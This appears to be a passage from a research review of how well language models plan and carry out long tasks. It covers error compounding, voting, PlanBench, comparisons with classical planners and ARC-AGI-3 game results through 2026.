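Errors may also cluster in a few places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that only *k* key tokens in a text carry much risk, which changes the formula to

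P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ · (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If 10 tokens out of 1,000 are key and each goes wrong 1 percent of the time, while the rest go wrong once in 100,000, the whole text is correct about 90 percent of the time. The chance of success still falls as the text gets longer, but much more slowly if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

Voting can go further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made all of them correctly. Each call to the model contained only what it needed for a single move. Software discarded replies that showed signs of trouble, such as a faulty format, and repeated the call until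 one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

At *p* = 0.99, a million-step task has about a 36 percent chance of success with a required lead of three votes, and about a 99 percent chance with a lead of four. Each vote added to the required lead makes errors roughly a hundred times rarer, so even a vastly longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

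LeCun's formula therefore doesn't set a limit on every system built around an LLM. But voting works only when the right answer is also the most common one, and Meyerson and colleagues had divided the puzzle into steps beforehand. They leave open how a system could find the best division of a task by itself.

### Measurements of long execution

Sinha and colleagues rearrange LeCun's formula to calculate how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to some level *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the task can have ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For an even chance of success, 99 percent reliability per step allows about 69 steps, and 99.9 percent allows about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, allows a task ten times as long.

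They then measured execution separately from planning by giving the models all the information they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, though, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models lasted longer, although they needed no knowledge beyond what they were given.

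The models also became less accurate on individual turns as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record was entirely correct, models with over 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the more new mistakes the models made, even though adding the new number properly to a wrong total counted as a correct turn. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. The models' errors were therefore not independent, and this dependence made long tasks harder than LeCun's formula predicts.

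Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Another test gave each model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Telling models to check their earlier answers had mixed results. The checks used up the context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

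A running total is much simpler than most work, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on written procedures of different lengths. As the procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs that carried out exactly the required number of steps fell by 57 and 54 percentage points in the two worst models, mostly because they left steps out. Other models were much more stable. Only 37 percent of the outputs with the required number of steps got every step right.

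*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on a task in which one wrong digit ruins the result. The model had to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, by making 196 tool calls and copying four large numbers correctly from call to call. If each step were 99 percent reliable, about 14 percent of runs would succeed. Of the 34 runs with the main provider that produced an answer, 21 (62 percent) were right.

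That figure overstates the model's performance because it excludes another 71 runs with the same provider that never produced an answer. In those runs, the model went in circles or stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run during development. If all 105 runs count, the success rate was 20 percent, which corresponds to a reliability of about 99.2 percent per step.

The harness strongly affected the results. Runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context. Several failed runs also skipped the same stretch, rounds 40 to 47 of the calculation, which is hard to explain as independent errors. A coding agent could avoid these failures by computing MD5 with a few lines of Python. But Sinha and colleagues point out that a lot of reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program, so the model has to carry out some steps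 itself.

### Why a general agent needs a world model

An agent can execute its plan reliably and still fail if the plan rests on wrong predictions about what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. They define a world model as an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every combination of the three.

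The theorem has conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, the rules must not change, and the agent must see the whole state. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. It doesn't matter how developers built or trained the agent. If the conditions hold, its choices alone determine an estimate of each probability *P* with an error of at most

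√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot has learned to deal with a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes, and a researcher wants to discover that number. The researcher tells the robot to push the door 100 times and gives it a choice of two goals: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. Each goal requires a different first action, so that action reveals the robot's choice. A competent robot bets on more than 20 openings when *r* is 20, and on at most 90 when *r* is 90. An optimal robot changes its bet at *r* = 70, so the researcher can infer the probability from the value of *r* where the bet changes.

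A less competent robot changes its bet somewhere near 70, which causes the error in the formula. For *P* = 0.7, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The researcher can recover the whole world model by repeating the procedure for other states and actions, although the robot never outputs a probability.

The result does not cover agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even when nothing useful about the probabilities can be learned from its choices. They also tested agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. When the agents did well on average, Richens and colleagues could still recover the probabilities with a low average error.

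None of this shows that a particular LLM has a good world model, because the theorem assumes the agent is competent. Someone would first have to show that an agent built on that LLM succeeds at these goals nearly as often as possible. Ordinary agents also work under conditions the theorem excludes. The invoice agent, for example, saw only the files it had opened, and a colleague could have changed one while it worked. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, but they must still be competent.

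The theorem concerns one environment at a time, so an agent could meet its conditions in a file system and fail them in a warehouse. Richens and colleagues add that their proof establishes that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. It also observes that there is still no general-purpose world model for the digital environments where LLM agents work, and sets out to train one.

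## Controlled tests of planning

In a planning test, the tester gives the model the starting state, the goal and every rule, so the model does not have to discover how its world works. A program then checks the plan, so nobody has to judge whether a plan that sounds sensible would work.

### A planning problem and its checker

A classical planning problem has five parts, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write as

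Π = ⟨*S*, *A*, γ, *s*₀, *G*⟩.

*S* is the set of possible states and *A* is the set of actions. The transition function γ (gamma) gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and has no value where the rules forbid the action. The problem starts in state *s*₀, and *G* is the set of states that satisfy the goal. A plan is a list of actions. It is valid if the rules allow each action when its turn comes and the last action leads to a state in *G*.

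Listing the states is rarely practical, since even ten blocks can form towers on a table in almost 59 million ways. Researchers therefore describe the rules in PDDL and let software work out the states as needed. This example comes from Blocksworld, a classic test domain in which a hand moves one block at a time:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (clear ?y) (holding ?x))
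  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
               (not (clear ?y)) (not (holding ?x))))

(:objects red blue)
(:init (on-table red) (clear red)
       (on-table blue) (clear blue) (hand-empty))
(:goal (on red blue))
```

The names with question marks stand for any block. The hand can stack one block on another only if it is holding the first and nothing is on top of the second. Another action, `pick-up`, needs an empty hand and a clear block on the table.

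A validator keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. Given the plan `(pick-up red)`, `(stack red blue)`, it starts from the five facts after `:init` and checks that they allow the first action. It deletes the facts that red is on the table, that red is clear and that the hand is empty, and adds `(holding red)`. Both conditions for stacking now hold, so it applies the effects of `stack`, finds `(on red blue)` on the list and accepts the plan. If a model had left out the first action, the validator would have rejected the plan because the hand was not holding red. VAL, the validator used in several of the experiments below, also reports which step failed and which condition was missing.

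Checking a plan is quick, but finding one can take an enormous search. The conventional programs for finding plans, called classical planners, first try the states that look closest to the goal. One old way to estimate that distance is to pretend that actions never make any fact false, which makes the problem easy. In three domains with small problems, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.93 between one such estimate and the length of the shortest plan.

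### The case that language models cannot plan

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a widely used test for language models, built from Blocksworld and Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. A typical prompt explains the rules in English, gives one solved example and ends with a new problem. Software translates the model's answer back into PDDL and validates it. A plan doesn't have to be the shortest to pass. In one sample, GPT-4 used six actions when four would have been enough, because it moved a block that wasn't in the way.

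PlanBench also includes versions of each domain that replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. Classical planners do just as well on these, but language models did far worse. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported results for six models of the time. Without a solved example, Claude 3 Opus solved 59 percent of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and GPT-4 solved 35 percent. With misleading names and no solved example, no model solved more than one problem. Adding a solved example raised the best score to only 26 out of 600, by GPT-4.

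Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that LLMs retrieve approximate plans from their training data and can't plan by themselves. They also argued that a system that spends a constant amount of time on each token, whatever the question, cannot be doing principled reasoning. But that argument applies to a single token, and the proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal show how much a model can gain by writing out steps. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that asking or training a model to write out steps changes the original task. That answer is fair for bare LLMs, but it does not cover reasoning models, which developers train to write such steps.

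They also had doubts because LLMs were bad at checking their own work. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised and revised its own answers, its score fell because it passed over correct colourings it had already found.

To explain why other researchers had reported that LLMs could plan, Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish knowing what actions a plan might involve from assembling those actions so that they don't interfere with each other. An LLM can easily produce a wedding plan that lists a venue, invitations and a cake. The plan looks good, but following it could mean sending the invitations before booking the venue. When the researchers removed such interactions from their test problems, LLMs did better.

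Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, keeps the model's knowledge and gives the checking to other software:

1. The LLM receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics tests the plan. One might be a validator for the rules, another a check on the user's preferences.
3. If a critic finds a fault, the system adds the criticism to the prompt and the LLM proposes another plan.
4. The loop ends when every critic accepts a plan.

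Any plan the system returns has passed the critics' checks, however unreliable the LLM is. But the system may return no plan, because the LLM may never propose a good one. The LLM does more here than in LLM+P, where it only translates for a planner. It can also help write the PDDL rules that the critics use, if people check those rules.

Within months, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, weakened the case that LLMs can't plan. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) called its results on PlanBench a "quantum improvement", though still far from a perfect score. o1 was also expensive to run. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) argued that an ordinary LLM with outside critics could sometimes match o1 for much less money, and with a guarantee that its plans were correct. Pairing o1 with such critics improved its results further.

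### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which suggested that reasoning models still had the underlying weakness. They tested models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder without changing the rules: Blocksworld, the Towers of Hanoi, a game of swapping red and blue checkers, and a river-crossing puzzle. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

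On the easiest puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models did no better with written reasoning than without it, and sometimes did worse. Reasoning helped on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero with or without it. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were usually well below their token limit. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference to where they failed on the Towers of Hanoi or the checkers game.

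Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, blamed the tests for the models' failures. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a model needs about ten tokens to write each one, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out anything above 12 or 13 disks. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, yet the original study counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the attempts succeeded, though there were too few for a proper statistical test.

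The objection about the boat was correct, and the revised study omits the impossible puzzles, as well as the Towers of Hanoi above 12 disks. But the limit on output does not explain the remaining failures. Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggested that they stopped early to save space. Stopping early would leave the list of moves unfinished, but Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255 that eight disks require.

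The program for 15 disks is also weak evidence of planning, since the method is in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues had barred tools for this reason. But failure at the Towers of Hanoi is weak evidence that a model can't plan, because a solver who knows the method has no decisions to make and only needs to execute it carefully. Meyerson and colleagues later showed that a model can complete a million moves of the puzzle with short prompts and voting.

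The river-crossing puzzle is better evidence for Apple's claim. With three pairs and a boat that holds two people, it can be solved in 11 moves, far too few for output limits to matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule by about the fifth move, although it could make a hundred correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that few were in the model's training data. If so, its performance depended more on familiarity than on the difficulty of the search. However, the result covers only one puzzle and models from early 2025.

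### New problems against the best planners

Three specialists in classical planning, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), made a much broader comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and the paper's current version includes models from 2026. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and some of the plans exceed 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench's Blocksworld problems.

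Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, served as the comparison, each with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners, solved 234, and the other two solved 227 and 204. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The table shows how many of the 45 problems in each domain the leading systems solved, both with the usual names and with random strings replacing them.

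| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: sandwiches for children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: robots painting a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: passengers in a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: vehicles exploring a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
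| Sokoban: pushing boxes around a grid | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collecting tools to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: vehicles delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of 11 problems is small given a single attempt at each problem, and the lead depends on the mix of domains. Gemini did best where plans repeat the same pattern, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Rovers it solved about half as many problems as Scorpion Maidu, and it was also clearly behind in Miconic and Sokoban. Picking the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems. Still, Gemini can compete with specialised search programs on problems of this size, which the models of 2024 could not do.

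Some models now keep most of that ability when the names in a problem are replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6 percent of the problems it had solved, GPT-5 lost 26 percent and DeepSeek-R1 lost 41 percent, while GPT-4.1 lost all 20 of its solved problems. The earlier pattern still appears in older models. Debnath and colleagues gradually replaced the names in 40 small Blocksworld problems, and the number that Qwen 2.5-72B solved fell from 27 with the original names to 19 with half of them replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more actions that were malformed or broke the rules.

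Renaming doesn't make a domain wholly unfamiliar, though. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain from the structure of the rules. For example, it could identify Sokoban from a grid with things to push, even though the names had been replaced. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and could then have used methods it remembered. It never identified the other four domains.

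Renaming hurt Gemini's scores no more in the domains it failed to recognise than in those it recognised, which suggests that the scores did not depend on recognition. Gemini lost 7 of the 141 problems it had solved in the unrecognised domains, and a net 7 of 104 in the recognised ones. It wrote much more when the names were gone, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The results are good evidence that it can work from the stated rules, although training on many similar planning problems could have taught it general techniques for this kind of test.

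DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the classical planners run on one processor core and usually finish within seconds. According to Corrêa and colleagues, LLMs also use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. A company that already has its problem in PDDL therefore has little reason to use an LLM to solve it.

The models also aren't guaranteed to find the shortest plan, or any plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch, which always works but can waste many moves. Corrêa and colleagues scored plans only on validity, and they say classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. Users also can't tell from the text alone whether a plan is valid, so the plans still need a validator. Kambhampati and colleagues were right about the value of outside checks,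 but their claim that LLMs can't produce executable plans without help no longer holds.

### Acting one step at a time

The models in Corrêa's tests wrote and submitted a whole plan. An agent normally acts, sees the result and acts again, which should be easier. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested both approaches on the same 50 problems, ten of which had no solution. Three of the five domains were standard, and the researchers invented the other two, which involved assigning hospital beds and distributing work among servers. The models received the rules in English, while a hidden PDDL version determined which actions were allowed.

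In the offline version, a model had to return a complete plan or declare the problem unsolvable. The best combination, GPT-4o with an instruction to think step by step, solved 31 of the 40 solvable problems, or 78 percent. In the online version, the agent used tools to check the rules or the current state and to carry out actions. An action that broke the rules ended the attempt. GPT-4o again did best, solving 16 out of 40.

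Acting step by step did not have to be harder, because an agent could have requested the full description in four calls, planned as the offline model did and then carried out the plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that such an agent would do at least as well as the offline model given enough calls, and every successful offline plan in their experiment fit within the limit. The problem therefore lay in how the agents worked. They checked the current state before only 7 percent of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Forbidden actions caused 84 percent of the failures on solvable problems.

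Prompting the same model to act as a critic did not help. The critic had the same history as the agent and couldn't check the state independently, so nearly as many forbidden actions got through as without it, and it used up calls by rejecting other actions.

The models were even worse at noticing that a goal was impossible. Impossible goals included building a circular tower of blocks and making a delivery in a city whose only truck had gone. Across all the methods, the models recognised an unsolvable problem in 32 of 360 attempts, or 9 percent. More than half of the correct answers in the offline version came from one problem, in which a robot had no usable gripper. The models wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable problems.

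All four models were old by the time the study appeared in October 2026: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, in versions from July and August 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025. None is a reasoning model. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods under test were designed for such models.

Problem size explains most of the difference between the study's offline results and Corrêa's. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o and also lacks reasoning training, solved only 20 of Corrêa's 360 problems, and GPT-4o would presumably have done no better. GPT-4o reached 78 percent in the study on much smaller problems, whose shortest plans had between 2 and 63 actions.

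Each model did worse when acting than when planning, and the models' age does not explain this because each was compared with itself. A reasoning model might close the gap by planning everything before its first action, but neither experiment tested this. Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for valid plans, so their results don't show whether the models can recognise impossible goals. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27 percent of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. That is better than 9 percent, but still too low for a person to rely on the model to identify impossible jobs.

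### Forgotten rules and lost counts

Many of these failures have little to do with search. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, asked DeepSeek V3 to find routes between two rooms on a grid of 64 squares. The prompt showed every wall, yet with simple instructions only 16 percent of the routes stayed on the grid and avoided the walls, and none of those reached the goal. Voting among five attempts raised the share of valid routes to 59 percent.

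Kumar and Cohen then used a simulator to find the first forbidden move in each of the model's practice attempts. They added a one-line correction to the prompt, such as a list of the possible moves from a particular square. After 60 practice problems, 89 percent of new routes were valid, and all of the valid routes reached the goal. Examples of complete routes helped far less, producing 9 percent success with ten times as much text. The model could evidently plan routes once the corrections had made the rules clear. It no longer needed the simulator after practice, which suggests using an outside checker only during practice instead of on every plan. This would require fewer checks but would not provide LLM-Modulo's guarantee.

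*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a very simple version of Sokoban. The player stands at one end of a straight corridor, the goal is at the other end and a single box lies between them. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction, so the only difficulty is making the right number of moves. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b all became unreliable once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. In some attempts, the model looped until it reached the token limit.

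Monti and colleagues see this as evidence of a fundamental limit on planning ahead. That is hard to reconcile with Corrêa's results, in which several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729. A corridor also requires no planning, because it offers no choices. Monti and colleagues themselves attribute most errors to miscounting the squares in a map drawn with rows of `#` characters. Corrêa's models read PDDL files, which name every location, and this probably helped them avoid the same mistake.

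Still, the result is discouraging for hybrid systems. Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a correct set of PDDL rules and a classical planner, so it only had to describe the map. Its accuracy improved modestly. The model made just seven PDDL syntax errors in 320 attempts, so the planner nearly always ran and found a plan, but often for a corridor of the wrong length. A planner can't detect that the model has misread the map. It can make up for weak search, however. On ordinary Sokoban puzzles, outside help had raised o1-preview's success rate from roughly 11 percent to 43 percent.

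### Planning outside a closed world

The tests use very simple worlds, where each action has one certain result, nothing changes unless the planner changes it, and the rules are complete. An agent in an office can't rely on any of this. Nobody gave the invoice agent a list of the words that might mean "unpaid", and no validator would have rejected its program for skipping a file marked "open".

Failures in the simple worlds are therefore more informative than successes, unless the format of the test caused them. A model that breaks the stated rules for two hospital beds is unlikely to follow them in a hospital with hundreds. A model that solves Rovers can keep a long sequence of actions consistent with rules it has been given. To plan in an unfamiliar place, it would also have to find out the rules, which is a different skill and needs its own tests. A robot would also have to cope with actions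 that fail.

In some ways, though, ordinary work is more forgiving than a planning test. An agent whose program crashes gets an error message and can try again, whereas one forbidden action invalidates an entire plan in Corrêa's experiment. Few office tasks need 1,000 correct steps without any feedback. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that forgiving environments can make a system look like a better planner than it is, because it can reach the goal by trial and error. That is harmless if the agent can undo its mistakes, but less so if it has already sent a payment or deleted a folder.

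Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend checking each action before the agent takes it. Someone has to write down what the check should allow. A hospital could plausibly do this for moving patients between beds, because the rules about wards and isolation already exist, but hardly anyone could do it for organising a wedding. An LLM can draft the rules, but if it misunderstands the situation, its plan may pass every check and still be wrong.

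## Tests in unfamiliar environments

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of Corrêa's planning problems than any of the three classical planners did. In March 2026 it scored 0.4 percent on a collection of small video games, most of which people can finish in a few minutes. The planning problems came with complete rules, but the games come without any, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

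ARC-AGI-3 is a game-based test by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and the test measures that efficiency by counting the moves a player needs in a game it has never seen.

### Games without instructions

The foundation explained the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, which language models receive as text. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

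Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that pressing buttons at random sometimes completes it, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and collide, or that some things on the screen pursue goals of their own. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

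The test targets four abilities. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* discusses a game, cd82, that requires all of them. The player has to explore, pressing keys until it discovers that one rotates a container and another dips it in paint. It has to model the game well enough to predict what a dip will do when the container faces a given way. It has to set its own goal, because nobody tells it to copy the picture in the top-left corner. Finally, it has to plan the rotations and dips and carry them out, adjusting the plan if something unexpected happens. PlanBench and similar tests cover only this last ability.

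Only 25 of the 135 games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 others and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different rules. The foundation took these precautions after its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It believes that companies trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours the test uses for those numbers, although they did not appear in the prompt.

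### How the scoring works

To find out how many moves people need, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. By this standard, the foundation reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of human play that the average tester scored only 48 percent.

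The human baseline for a level, *h*, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People who gave up don't count, so the baseline describes successful players. If an agent completes the level in *a* actions, its score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

Squaring the ratio makes wasted moves expensive, and the limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, where level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels as follows:

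| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0.00 |

The agent completed four of the five levels, but its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 32 percent. The overall score is the mean across all games. An agent that completed every level but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25 percent.

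Even on this strict scale, a score below 1 percent is close to total failure. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.5 percent by completing only the first level in 4 of the 55 games at human pace.

The formula counts only moves made in the game, so a system can reason for an hour, or try a thousand moves in a simulation it has written, without lowering its score.

### Results in 2026

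When the test came out in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the commercial models, with 0.5 percent, and GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored lower than Gemini. In a trial competition the previous summer, a small image-processing network had scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen and explored as widely as it could. The games were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the commercial models evidently didn't do badly for lack of general knowledge.

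The next two models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize reviewed 160 records of their play to find out why. Coding agents compared the records with a written solution for each game, and people checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but not why it mattered. In cd82, Opus knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint, but it never combined the two to copy the picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, and at various times the models explained what they saw in terms of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong. Here, familiar patterns led models to waste moves on rules from the wrong game, though such patterns may help with a renamed planning problem.

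Completing a level could also mislead a model. Opus finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to any. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept considering other games it might be playing.

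Some of this confusion came from the test's harness. OpenAI examined its newer model GPT-5.6 Sol in July and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 squares, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens, while people need around 50 moves for one level of the public game vc33. GPT-5.5 kept reopening settled questions, roughly as one would expect if it lost the reasoning behind each move. Forgetting is a poor explanation for Opus's trouble in ka59, though, because Opus held on to an idea it should have dropped.

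Scores began to rise in June, when Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 percent. ARC Prize had also changed its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000, so part of the later improvement may come from the new prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in early July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

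*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model writes. It scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI does in its own products.

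ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that other companies caught up within weeks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent in November. The page does not give the harness for each score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's 4 December results, gives the standard scores for three of the newer models.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
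| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

Astra can work out unfamiliar games, but this ability is still far from universal among recent LLMs. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 percent on the older grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8 percent on these games. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1 percent on the games in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 percent in October.

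### What Astra did in the games

With the Provider Adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Once the newest models learn how a game works, they play it about as efficiently as people do. These results surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even an AI that solved the games to explore much more than a person.

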